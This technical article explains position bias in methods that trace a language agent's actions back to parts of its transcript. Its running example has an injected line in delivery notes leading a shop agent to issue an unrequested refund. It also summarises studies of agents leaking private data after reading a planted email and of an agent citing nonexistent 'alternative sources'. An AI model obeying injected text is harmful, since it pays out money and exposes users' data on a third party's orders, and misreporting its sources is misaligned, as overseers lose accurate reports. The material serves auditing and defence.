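# Position bias in attributing a language agent's actions to earlier parts of its transcript

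## What it means to trace an agent's action to its transcript

A language agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools. It may search the web, query a database, send a message or move money, and after each result the model writes the next step. Sometimes an agent does something nobody asked for, and investigators want to know which earlier instruction, tool output or planted text led to it. Several methods score each earlier piece of text. Position bias is the tendency of these scores to be higher in some parts of the transcript than in others, regardless of what caused the action. It is hard to discuss this bias without first deciding what the scores should measure.

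### The record of a run

A run's transcript is the ordered record of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's messages, the agent's text and tool calls, and the tools' outputs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists much the same contents and reports that, among 6,390 runs on cybersecurity tasks, many transcripts were as long as a novel.

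The model behind an agent usually retains nothing from one step to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, the developer's software sends the full conversation history, including earlier tool calls, with every request. The model therefore generates each action from all the text before it, and any part of that text, from the first line of the system prompt to the latest tool output, could have influenced the action.

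The transcript can still differ from the model's actual input. Some agents replace older history with a summary, so the model no longer receives the original words. A log can also lack the model's reasoning. Anthropic's API, for example, returns an empty reasoning field unless the developer requests a summary.

A component is a unit of the transcript that can receive credit for an action, and the target action is the one whose causes the investigator wants to find. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool call and its output as a single component because together they make up one exchange with the outside world, and the examples here do the same. Attribution distance is the number of components from the target action back to its cause, so a cause immediately before the action is at distance 1.

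### A refund nobody asked for

A small invented case will serve throughout. A shop runs a customer-service agent that can look things up and issue refunds.

| Component | What it holds | Distance from the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt: refund only when the customer asks for it | 8 |
| 2 | The user asks where an order is | 7 |
| 3 | Tool output: delivery notes, with an injected line asking for a refund | 6 |
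| 4 | The agent's note that a refund is due | 5 |
| 5 | Routine lookup: delivery address | 4 |
| 6 | Routine lookup: shipping method | 3 |
| 7 | Routine lookup: payment method | 2 |
| 8 | Lookup that returns the order number | 1 |
| Target | The agent refunds that order | |

Injected text means instructions that a third party has planted in material the agent reads, here the delivery notes. A careful reader would trace the action to component 3, because the user wanted to know where a parcel was, the system prompt discourages a refund, and nothing else before the agent's note gives a reason for one.

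Someone who starts reading at the end of the log would probably not find the injected line. The last four components look like ordinary steps in preparing a refund. Component 8 is next to the action and contains the same order number, so it looks closely connected. In component 4, the agent gives a reason in its own words without mentioning where the idea came from. The injected line is in component 3, inside what looks like an ordinary set of delivery notes.

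Even the distance of 6 depends on the convention. If calls and outputs count separately, the same line is 10 components from the refund.

### The task as Qian and colleagues set it out

Qian, Wang and colleagues introduced the task in this form in *The Why Behind the Action* (January 2026), where they call it agentic attribution. At step *t*, an agent has a history H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t) of observations *o* and actions *a*, and the model draws its next action from a distribution conditioned on H_t. They divide the history into components and look for a function that gives each one an attribution score, a single number for its contribution to the final action. A second function then scores the sentences inside the high-scoring components.

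Qian and colleagues' opening example also involves a refund. A customer asks about a delayed shipment, and the agent refunds the money because of a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores. Nothing in this run failed, and the customer may well be pleased. Most earlier work looked for the faulty step in runs that had visibly gone wrong, so it doesn't cover this case. Qian and colleagues ask why the agent acted as it did, whether the outcome was good or bad.

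The refund is an illustration. The paper tests its method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, three of them driven by memory and five by tools. Half show ordinary good behaviour, such as adding up costs from a procurement file. In one of the others, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair, and the method gives the top score to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped earn $800. In another, an agent fails to find a report, writes a training manual anyway and says it drew on "alternative sources"; the method traces the content to the user's prompt. In the case closest to the shop's refund, an agent reads an email that contains a planted instruction and then leaks private address data. The method picks out the tool output that held the email and, within it, the planted sentence.

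These are well-chosen demonstrations more than a measurement of accuracy. For the numerical comparison, five annotators marked the sentences most likely to have contributed, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The default method ranked a correct sentence first in 93.75% of cases (Hit@1), against 81.25% for removing one sentence at a time. But the comparison covers only sentences within components the method had already selected, so it doesn't measure how often that selection is right. The annotators also chose their labels by reading. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to such labels in the related field of failure analysis, arguing that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the outcome.

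### How a component gets a score

Most of the scores use log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target action in a given context. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each in turn. The probability of the whole action is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the model gives the refund call a probability of 0.8 after reading all eight components. The natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.22. Without component 4, the probability drops to 0.2, whose logarithm is −1.61. Removing component 4 therefore lowers the log-likelihood by 1.39, which can be used as that component's attribution score. Chen and colleagues divide such differences by the number of tokens in the action to make long and short actions comparable.

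A score of 1.39 means little alone. What investigators use is the ranking, and three families of methods produce one.

*Attention-based methods* take the attention weights the model assigns to every earlier token as it generates each new one. They add up the weights for each component.

*Gradient-based methods* measure how sensitive the log-likelihood is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each earlier token. One backward pass through the model, the same computation that training uses, gives this sensitivity for every token.

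*Removal-based methods* change the text and recompute the log-likelihood. Leave-one-out deletes one component from the full transcript, as in the sum above. Incremental scoring, which Qian and colleagues use for components, adds them in order and records how much the log-likelihood rises with each one.

Attention weights and gradients require access to a model's internals, but many deployed agents run on models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. Investigators then compute the scores on a proxy, an open model that reads the same transcript. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) found that a good proxy need not imitate the acting model closely. Some proxies located the sources of the recorded actions better than the acting model did, even though they reproduced those actions less well.

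### Direct and total effects

In the refund run, deleting only the injected line from component 3 might lower the probability of the refund just from 0.8 to 0.7, because the transcript still contains the agent's note that a refund is due and the lookups that prepare for it. That gives the line a score of 0.13, about a tenth of the note's score. Yet if the line had never been there, the agent would probably have told the customer where the parcel was and written no such note.

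The two results use different definitions of a component's effect. The direct effect is the component's influence on the action when all later text is held fixed. The total effect also includes its influence through any changes it caused in later steps. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that a single pass through a model isn't divided into earlier and later decisions. Because an agent run is divided this way, a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect.

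Mahale works the difference out on an artificial chain of four steps, two of which do nothing. Of the others, one is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the other is a tool call that copies the retrieval nine times in ten. The outcome is the average of the two values. Take a run in which both were 1, so that the outcome was 1, and draw the retrieval again:

- With the tool call pinned at 1, the expected outcome is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25.
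- If the tool call copies the new retrieval, as it copied the old one, the expected outcome is 0.5 and the total effect is −0.5.

Half of the retrieval's influence passes through the later step, so a method that holds that step fixed misses half the influence. In the refund run, the missing share would be far larger.

Measuring a component's total effect means changing the component and letting the agent regenerate everything after it. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) defines its interventions this way and repeats each one many times, because the same agent can act differently each time.

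An agent's steps can change things outside the transcript, such as files, bookings and balances. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that editing only the history the agent sees, without undoing these changes, still yields a kind of direct effect. To measure the total effect, the rerun has to branch off before the event. This hardly matters in the shop example, because the lookups alter nothing. If the agent had cancelled the order at component 4, however, cleaning up the transcript while leaving the order cancelled would create a situation the agent could scarcely have reached.

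Measuring either kind of effect does not establish who is at fault. The injected line may have the largest total effect on the refund, but text cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. That might fall on the person who planted the line, the shop that let an agent pay out money without approval, or the software supplier, depending on what each of them knew and had promised. Liu and colleagues warn that the traces their system recovers do not assign responsibility to individuals and should support human judgment, not replace it.

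### Influence, first error and origin

"Why did the agent do that?" can stand for at least three different requests, and the refund run has a different answer to each.

Someone may want to know what influenced the action. For the refund, that is mainly component 3, acting through component 4. Even this question can have more than one answer. In 60 simulated runs of Mahale's chain, a rule that selects the step at which the outcome became settled chose the tool call every time, while a rule that selects the step with the largest total effect chose the retrieval in 52 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible and concludes that anyone reporting an attribution must state which one they mean.

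When debugging, a developer more often wants to find the first error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistaken action whose correction, with the later steps adjusted to match, would turn a failed run into a successful one. If a run contains several, they take the earliest. In the refund run that is component 4, where the agent took a line in the delivery notes for a valid reason to pay. Reading the notes was not itself a mistake. If the refund isn't counted as a failure, the run has no decisive error.

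The remaining request is to find the text that supplied the order number. That was component 8, which had no part in the decision to refund. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark of 1,396 audit questions around this distinction between the reasons for an action and the source of its details. In their example, an airline agent cancels a booking because of the company's policy and the customer's confirmation, but takes the reservation number from the customer's first request. Details can be hard to trace because the same value may appear more than once. One of their agents found the ZIP code 77242 in a customer's order history at step 12 and used it again at step 17, and their method wrongly named step 17 as the source. Of the method's wrong answers to questions about such values, 73.3% picked a later mention.

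The usual scores mix these requests together because the log-likelihood covers the entire action, including the digits of the order number. Without component 8, the model has to guess that number. If it has six digits and the model does no better than chance on each, the log-likelihood falls by 13.8, about ten times the fall for the agent's note. Component 8 then ranks first, although it gave the agent no reason to refund anything. Liu and colleagues avoid this by scoring the recorded action against an alternative that lacks only the aspect in question, such as the same action with the order number left unspecified.

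*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey by Liu and Li (2026), ranks tracing where a detail came from as weaker evidence than altering an event and rerunning the agent, because text can pass into an action without affecting the result.

A precise question can still have more than one plausible answer. In the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, every question specifies what to trace, yet at least one reviewer flagged the labelled source in 246 of the 1,396 cases. In these cases the reviewers had found another component that could plausibly count as the source, and a second look turned up no clear labelling errors.

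## Telling a biased method from a model that really favours some positions

A method that gives most of the credit for the refund to the last few lookups may have a position bias. It may also be right, because language models use text in some positions more than in others. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs a measure of each component's influence that does not come from the method under test.

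### How a model's use of text varies with position

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and several documents, one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. The models answered best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle, an effect that became known as "lost in the middle". According to MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), an assistant searching a 30-page affidavit for a phrase is more likely to find it if it is on the first or last pages.

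Later studies disagreed about the effect, and some found no dip. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, attributed much of the disagreement to input length. They measured length as a share of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, and tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The dip was strongest when the input filled no more than about half the window. Beyond that, accuracy for text at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for text at the end held up, so the models did better with text the closer it was to the end. This suggests that the pattern can change during an agent's run. A system prompt may benefit from coming first while the transcript is short, then lose that benefit as the transcript grows.

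The effect of position also depends on the model. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues put the relevant document in every position among five or ten documents. When the other documents were on related subjects, Llama 2 and Solar generally did worse with the relevant document at the end, and Mixtral did worse with it at the beginning. In one setting, Llama 2 did best with it in the middle.

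The surrounding text can matter as much as the position. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Context Rot Evaluation, a test that places a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long input and varies the filler around it. With 64,000 tokens of other problems and their solutions as filler, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems at the end and 8% in the middle. With unrelated prose as filler, it did two percentage points better in the middle than at the end. Three of four newer models stayed within six points of their end accuracy with solved problems as filler. But with unanswered problems as filler, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on model and length. Some of that loss may come from confusion about which question to answer, which Zhang and colleagues could not rule out. They used only 50 problems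 per condition, so the small differences are unreliable.

Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Basin*, found a similar U-shape in attention weights. They averaged the attention from a question's tokens to each document, and in all ten models the first and last documents received the most. When they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", the U-shape disappeared. The pattern therefore follows the boundaries between blocks of text, and an agent's transcript has many of these boundaries.

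### Where the preferences come from

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer uses attention to update every token's representation with information from other tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the research behind MIT's article, analyses two design features that have opposing effects.

One reason a model may really favour early positions is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Every later token can therefore attend to the first one. From the second layer onwards, the first token also influences the end of the text indirectly, through the tokens that have already attended to it, and each added layer creates more of these routes. For a model made of attention alone, Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share of the final mixture approaches 1 as the number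 of layers grows, whatever the text is about.

The other feature is the position encoding, which gives the model information about where tokens stand and usually weakens the links between distant ones. In a simple version, attention within one layer shrinks as e^(−mx), where *x* is the distance in tokens and *m* sets how steeply it falls. After *t* layers, the share of a token at distance *x* is, up to constant factors,

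C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

The first term is a binomial coefficient that counts the routes through the layers. It grows with distance while the second term shrinks, and their product peaks at about x = t / (e^m − 1). With 30 layers, the peak lies about 285 tokens back when *m* = 0.1 and about 46 tokens back when *m* = 0.5. Steeper decay moves the peak towards recent text, and extra layers move it towards the beginning.

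Real models do not concentrate all influence on the first token, and Wu and colleagues left that as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added residual connections to the analysis. These carry each token's representation past a layer unchanged, which preserves the influence of the latest tokens. The calculated influence profiles were often U-shaped. Across ten models and several collections of text, their average mismatch with measured influence fell from 0.62 to 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the U-shape even in untrained networks with random weights.

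Training data also seems to play a part. In the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, accuracy dipped in the middle only when the training examples favoured both ends. This is compatible with Chowdhury's finding of a U-shape before training, because Chowdhury measured gradients and explicitly does not claim that they measure retrieval accuracy.

The same caution applies to the "measured influence" above. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured it mainly with gradients, one of the attribution methods in question here, though they also checked the result by blanking out tokens. Without such a check, a U-shaped gradient profile could mean that the model uses the start and end of its input more, or only that gradients are larger there.

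### Position effects in agent runs

Every new step moves an agent's standing instructions further from its next action. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. Over the same turns, it always included an incident number that another instruction required. Both instructions moved back by the same amount, so distance alone can't explain why compliance fell for only one of them.

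The wording of an instruction also affects how well a model follows it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a study of agents under pressure to abandon their goals, compared two versions of a system prompt. GPT-5-Mini struggled to keep to its goal under the vaguer version, but kept to it consistently when the prompt stated explicitly that it had to use the entire budget.

An instruction can also lose its effect while the model can still recall it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) separates recalling a constraint from complying with it, so asking an agent to repeat its instructions does not measure their influence.

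Studies of injected text come closer to a controlled test, because they can put the same wording in different places. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents followed injected text more often at the end of a source than at the start. The difference was clear in one of three settings and very small in another. Across 24 orders and 1,440 tests, the order in which the agent read the sources made little difference. *LongPIBench* (2026) likewise reports that injected text has the least effect at the front of a long document. *ToolHazard* (2026) found a similar pattern within a tool output, but across steps, text that the agent read earlier had more effect.

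Part of the disagreement about steps may come from which runs each study counts. Guo and colleagues generally count only runs in which the agent read the injected text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) counted all runs and found a much smaller effect at later tool calls. But in that study, more than half of the runs at every position after the first ended before the agent reached the text. Counting those runs will produce a decline in the measured effect even if the model treats every position alike.

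These results show a preference for later text within a single source, but they don't establish a general pattern for how that preference changes with distance across a whole transcript. An investigator therefore can't reuse a distance correction from another model or task.

### A definition of position bias

Let *S* be a component's attribution score, *D* its distance from the target action and *I* its influence, measured separately. The position bias at distance *d*, for components of influence *v*, is

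b(d, v) = E[S | I = v, D = d] − E[S | I = v]

E is the average over many components and transcripts, restricted to components that meet the conditions after the bar. The first term is the average score of components with influence *v* at distance *d*. The second is the average score of all components with influence *v*, at any distance. If b(d, v) is zero everywhere, components with equal influence get equal credit on average, whatever their distance. A positive value at distance 1 means that the method gives the component next to the action more credit than its influence warrants.

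A plot of average score against distance doesn't show this quantity, because it mixes two things:

E[S | D = d] = Σ_v P(I = v | D = d) · E[S | I = v, D = d]

P(I = v | D = d) is the share of components at distance *d* that have influence *v*. It describes the run, while the other factor describes the method. Suppose half the components at distance 1 and a tenth of those at distance 6 have an influence of 1, and the rest have none. A method that reports influence perfectly will give average scores of 0.5 and 0.1, so the nearer components get five times the credit without any bias. If the average scores for these runs were instead the same at every distance, that would be a reason to suspect bias.

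The definition depends on which influence *I* stands for. In the refund run, the injected line has a small direct effect and a large total effect. A score can match direct effects at every distance and still be too low for early components when compared with total effects, so anyone claiming bias has to state which effect they used.

The comparison should be between components of similar length and kind, because long components collect more attention than short ones and a system prompt differs from a tool output in more than position. Noise in *I* can also make a perfect method look biased towards recent text. If recent components usually have more influence, then among components with the same measured *I*, the recent ones will tend to have more true influence. More reruns per component reduce this error.

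### Four tests of a method

The most direct test moves the same text to several positions and measures both its attribution score and its influence on the model at each one. Wu and colleagues measured influence this way in their small networks. They placed identical items at two positions, changed which one carried the right answer, and took the difference in accuracy. Because the content was equal, the difference showed the network's own preference. A test of an attribution method also has to record the scores.

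In the refund run, deleting the injected line from component 3 gave the line a score of 0.13. Suppose investigators put the line in component 7 instead, and a second method doubles its score. If the line's measured influence has also doubled, the method has tracked a real change. If the influence is the same as before, the increase comes from the method's position bias. Influence must be measured independently of the method being tested, because leave-one-out will always pass a test that uses leave-one-out as the standard.

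Investigators can run a test that takes less work by inserting filler text, which has no influence on the action, at various distances from the action and recording the scores it gets. Filler is the case *v* = 0 in the definition, so any regular pattern in its scores is background that the method produces even when the text has no influence. Yi and colleagues did something similar with placeholder documents. They averaged the attention at each position over as few as 400 inputs to get a profile of the model's positional preferences.

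Irrelevant filler can still affect an agent's action. Hutter and colleagues found that adding random documents sometimes improved Mixtral's answers compared with giving it the relevant document alone. Investigators therefore have to confirm that removing the filler leaves the action's probability unchanged. The filler also needs the headers and markers of a real component, since the U-shape in attention vanished without them. Even a method that gives filler equal scores at every position might exaggerate the influence of recent text that does matter.

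A third test compares the method with a rule that ignores the content, such as "always name the last component". Suppose the last component is the true cause in 60 of 100 cases, so the rule scores 60%. A method that scores 66% does slightly better, but most of its success could still come from position. For example, it might find 58 of those 60 causes but only 8 of the other 40, and name the last component in 28 of the 32 cases it gets wrong there. The comparison shows how well a method can score on the benchmark by position alone, and whether the method being tested improves on that. It can't prove bias by itself, because a good method will agree with the rule whenever the last component really is the cause.

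The remaining test looks at where the wrong answers fall. In Context Rot Evaluation, 76% of the first five models' wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to some filler problem. At the end, 22% did, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of those matches to coincidence. This difference suggests that the surrounding problems interfered with the models' answers, which the accuracy figures alone could not show.

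The equivalent for attribution is to record how far each wrongly chosen component is from the action and compare those distances with chance. In the refund run, five of the seven wrong components come after the injected line, so random errors would fall on a later component 71% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' audit benchmark, 73.3% of wrong answers about repeated values picked a later mention, and this figure should also be compared with chance. The source of a value will often be its first mention, so most of the possible wrong answers are later mentions. An excess over chance is better evidence of position bias, but the content of the later components may still make them more likely to be chosen.

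### Why accuracy can fall with distance without bias

A method must distinguish a cause at distance 20 from at least 19 other candidates, because 19 components lie between it and the action, while a cause at distance 1 may have hardly any other candidates.

Suppose a method has no preference for any position, and each wrong component independently has a 5% chance of outscoring the true cause. With *n* components, the method ranks the cause first with probability 0.95^(n−1), which is 95% with two components, 70% with eight and 38% with twenty. A plot of this probability against distance would look like a strong preference for recent text.

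Comparing only transcripts with the same number of components removes this effect, but some rivals may still be more plausible than others. In one set of five-document tests, Hutter and colleagues found that moving the relevant document from first to last lowered Llama 2's score by 12.45% when the other documents were on related subjects, and by 1.16% when they were random. In an agent's transcript, a distant cause has had time to produce related text. The injected line led to the agent's note that a refund is due, and that note is a far more plausible rival than a shipping method.

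### Why shuffling breaks a transcript

Researchers can correct for position bias among retrieved documents simply by presenting them in many orders and averaging the scores, so that each document appears equally often in each position. This works because the documents don't depend on each other. Yi and colleagues could run all six orders of two relevant documents and one irrelevant one because every order was a sensible input.

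The steps of a transcript depend on one another. If a shuffle puts the agent's note before the delivery notes, the agent appears to act on a line it has not yet read. The model may then give the refund a lower probability just because the transcript no longer makes sense, and the change in score would be weak evidence about the effect of position. The eight components of the refund run have 40,320 possible orders. If only the four lookups at the end can be reordered, 24 of those orders are coherent, and in all 24 the injected line, the component whose position matters most, stays at distance 6.

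Investigators can instead add harmless steps between the cause and the action, which increases the distance but also adds other possible causes. Or they can plant the same text in a different source and run the agent again. Guo and colleagues varied reading order this way, using actual runs, so each transcript was coherent. However, the agent writes new steps each time, and a line it reads early can influence the action through more of those steps. This may change the line's total effect, so investigators have to measure that effect again in every version.

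## Attention weights as evidence

A language model computes attention weights whenever it generates a token, so an investigator with access to its internals can get them with almost no extra computation. The weights look like a record of which parts of the transcript the model was using. Each token of the refund call divided its attention among the delivery notes, the system prompt and other components, in shares that add up to 1. But a single action involves thousands of these sets of shares, and an attribution method has to reduce them to one number per component. Position affects both the weights and the way a method combines them.

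### From queries and keys to one score per component

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes three lists of numbers from every token's representation: a query, a key and a value. To process one token, the head multiplies that token's query *q* by the key *k_j* of each token it can see, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the list's length *d*:

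β_j = (q · k_j) / √d

A function called softmax then turns these numbers into weights:

α_j = e^(β_j) / Σ_i e^(β_i)

If a head can attend to only two tokens and their β values are 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The head mixes the two tokens' value vectors in those proportions, and the layer adds the result to the current token's representation.

Every token of the action has one row of weights per head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a refund call of 40 tokens comes with 40,960 rows, each covering the whole transcript. The simplest method averages them all. With *L* layers, *H* heads and |Y| tokens in the action, token *i* of the transcript gets

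A_i = (1 / (L · H · |Y|)) · Σ_l Σ_h Σ_j α_i^(l, h, j)

where α_i^(l, h, j) is the weight that the action's token *j* puts on token *i* in head *h* of layer *l*.

A method can also use only some of the rows. *MindGuard* (2025), a system for finding poisoned tool descriptions, uses the attention from the tool's name to find what controlled the choice of tool. In the refund run, this would keep the order number's digits, which lead back to component 8, from outweighing whatever made the agent choose a refund.

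The method then has to combine the token scores A_i within each component. Suppose three components of the refund run have these invented weights, where the ten strongest tokens in the delivery notes are the injected line:

| Component | Tokens and their weights | Sum | Average | Average of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: system prompt | 1,000 at 0.0002 | 0.200 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 3: delivery notes | 10 at 0.008, 190 at 0.0002 | 0.118 | 0.0006 | 0.0080 |
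| 8: order number | 20 at 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The sum ranks the system prompt first because it is long, although none of its tokens stands out. The average ranks the order number first, because 190 routine tokens dilute the injected line. Only the last column ranks the delivery notes first. Differences in length easily produce a position effect in agent transcripts, because a long system prompt always comes first and some tools always return long outputs.

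### Weight that collects on the first token

The weights in a row have to add up to 1 even when the transcript contains nothing useful to that head. Trained models usually put the surplus on the first token, often a marker that opens every input and has no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that Llama 3.1 405B put almost 80% of its attention on the opening marker for a typical prompt. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a model with standard fine-tuning put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context in a 4,096-token sample from a multi-turn agent run.

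Barbero and colleagues explain the sink as a way for a head to do almost nothing. One head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker's value vector is the smallest in that head, so adding it hardly changes the head's output. A token with a large attention weight can therefore contribute very little. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a value of size 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a value of size 1 contributes 0.2.

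*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the causal mask makes the first token a natural place for surplus attention. All later tokens can attend to it, and attention never updates it with information from the rest of the text. If all inputs open with the same marker, its representation is the same in every transcript, so the weight on it is not evidence about which component caused the action. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that sinks contain global information that shapes the output. In an ordinary text model, that could be true of later sinks but not of a fixed opening marker.

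An investigator who counts the marker as part of the system prompt will find that the system prompt "caused" nearly every action. Excluding the marker is easy and removes the worst of this error. Heads still count unequally in the average, because their sinks differ in strength. *Surgery* (2026) reports that in Llama3-8B-Instruct the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink and the first head of layer 1 a weak one. A head that puts 95% of its weight on the marker has 5% left for the transcript, while a head without a sink has nearly 100%. The second head then counts about twenty times as much in the average, whether or not it has anything to do with the action. Sinks also form on other tokens. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found attention concentrated on a few tokens in each text, such as full stops.

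Some newer models hardly have a first-token sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a gate that lets a head output almost nothing, so surplus weight no longer has to go to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. Newer designs can also have fewer attention weights to examine. Rizwan and colleagues count 69 layers out of 93 in Kimi K3, an open-weight model, that keep a running state of fixed size. These layers have no softmax weights, so an attention score would cover only the other 24.

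Removing the sink does not necessarily remove other position bias. Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about a million parameters each, in which the first token's share of attention and the gap between recall of late and early text changed independently. This is weak evidence about large models because these models were so small and the gate did not have its published effect in them.

### Preference for nearby text

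Position encodings can lower β for distant tokens, and softmax turns a difference in β into a ratio of weights. If an encoding subtracts 0.002 from β for each token of distance, and the same sentence appears 600 tokens and 100 tokens before the action, the later copy gets e^(0.002 × 500), or about 2.7, times the weight of the earlier one. The rotary encodings in most open models don't lower β this regularly, so investigators have to measure the ratio for each model.

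Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, measured attention on lists of six tool definitions, which a model reads before it chooses a tool. The score was the attention on the correct tool's definition minus the average attention on the others. Across four small open models, it was 0.0449 when the correct tool came first in the list, 0.0271 in the middle and 0.0405 at the end. The score was 40% lower in the middle than at the start, while the models' success at choosing barely changed. This looks like position bias in the score. However, the models nearly always chose correctly, so a real difference in the definition's influence on the choice could have gone unnoticed.

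Investigators can try to subtract the position effect. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes a calibration method from 2024 that moves a dummy text through the context, runs the model once per position, records the attention the dummy receives, and subtracts it from the attention on the real texts. This works if position adds a fixed amount to every text's attention, but position may multiply attention instead. Suppose the last position doubles attention, so that the dummy gets 0.04 there and 0.02 elsewhere, and an influential text gets 0.4 there and 0.2 elsewhere. After subtraction, the influential text still gets twice as much attention in the last position (0.36) as elsewhere (0.18). *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) estimates the bias curve from the prompt itself and finds that correcting for the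 bias is not enough to sort documents by attention in a single pass.

The causal mask gives late text a further advantage, because the tokens just before the action have had the most text to draw on.

### Mixing across layers

After the first layer, a token's representation also contains information from other tokens, so attention to that token in a later layer is attention to the combined information.

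This example uses two layers with one head each and ignores residual connections and differences in the size of values. In layer 1, a token in the agent's note that a refund is due takes half its content from the injected line. In layer 2, a token of the refund call puts a weight of 0.6 on the note and 0.1 on the line. The layer 2 weights attribute six times as much of the result to the note as to the line, because they count everything that arrived through the note as the note's own. Half of it came from the line, so the line supplied 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the result and the note only 0.3.

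All this happens within one pass through the model. The note's wording has a separate influence, which would remain if someone deleted the delivery notes.

The harm from mixing depends on where the carrier is. Wang and colleagues suspect that models use full stops to gather information about the preceding sentence. A full stop belongs to the same component as its sentence, so the component's total is still correct even if the scores for single words are not. But the agent's note and the injected line are in different components, and the action is attributed to the closer one.

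Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows the routes by multiplying the weights along each one and adding up the products, as in the calculation above. Over many layers, this can produce the opposite bias. Wu and colleagues' proof that the first token's share approaches 1 in an attention-only model applies to these products. Barbero and colleagues show that a similar sum, multiplied by a constant, sets an upper limit on how strongly a change in one token can affect another, but it doesn't estimate the actual size of the effect.

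### Whether attention explains an action

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output is older than language agents. In 2019 Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and that one could often alter the weights without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith found that the weights partly predicted the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) recount the dispute in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They treat it as an empirical question and consider attention useful for attribution to the extent that it predicts the effect of removing text.

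Chen's experiments show why neither side has a complete answer. Three models each chose tools for 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test, and made 198 wrong choices in total. In 80% of these failures, the correct tool's definition had received the most attention just before the choice, compared with 21% expected by chance. When Chen increased the model's attention to that definition, 91% of the failures became correct choices. Attention therefore affects what a model does, but in these failures an investigator who picked the definition with the most attention would usually have named one that the model did not follow.

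How well attention separates right choices from wrong ones also depends on when it is measured. On the same tasks, Chen found that a correct choice scored higher than a wrong one 89% of the time with attention from the generated answer, and 79% of the time with attention from just before it. Attention from the answer has an unfair advantage because it includes the tool name the model has just written, but leaving out the name tokens lowered the 89% only slightly. In a scripted test with several steps, the score from just before the choice did no better than chance for one of two models.

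### AttnTrace

Wang and colleagues designed AttnTrace to find malicious texts after an attack has succeeded. It starts from the average attention A_i and makes two changes.

It scores each text by its five strongest tokens instead of all of them, as in the last column of the table above. Wang and colleagues argue that a few tokens with high weights identify an influential text, and that the weights on the rest are mostly noise. Their texts were usually 100-word passages with similar numbers of tokens, but agent components vary far more in length. If one token in a hundred gets a stray high weight, a component of 20 tokens will usually have none, while one of 1,000 tokens will have about ten, enough to fill its top five.

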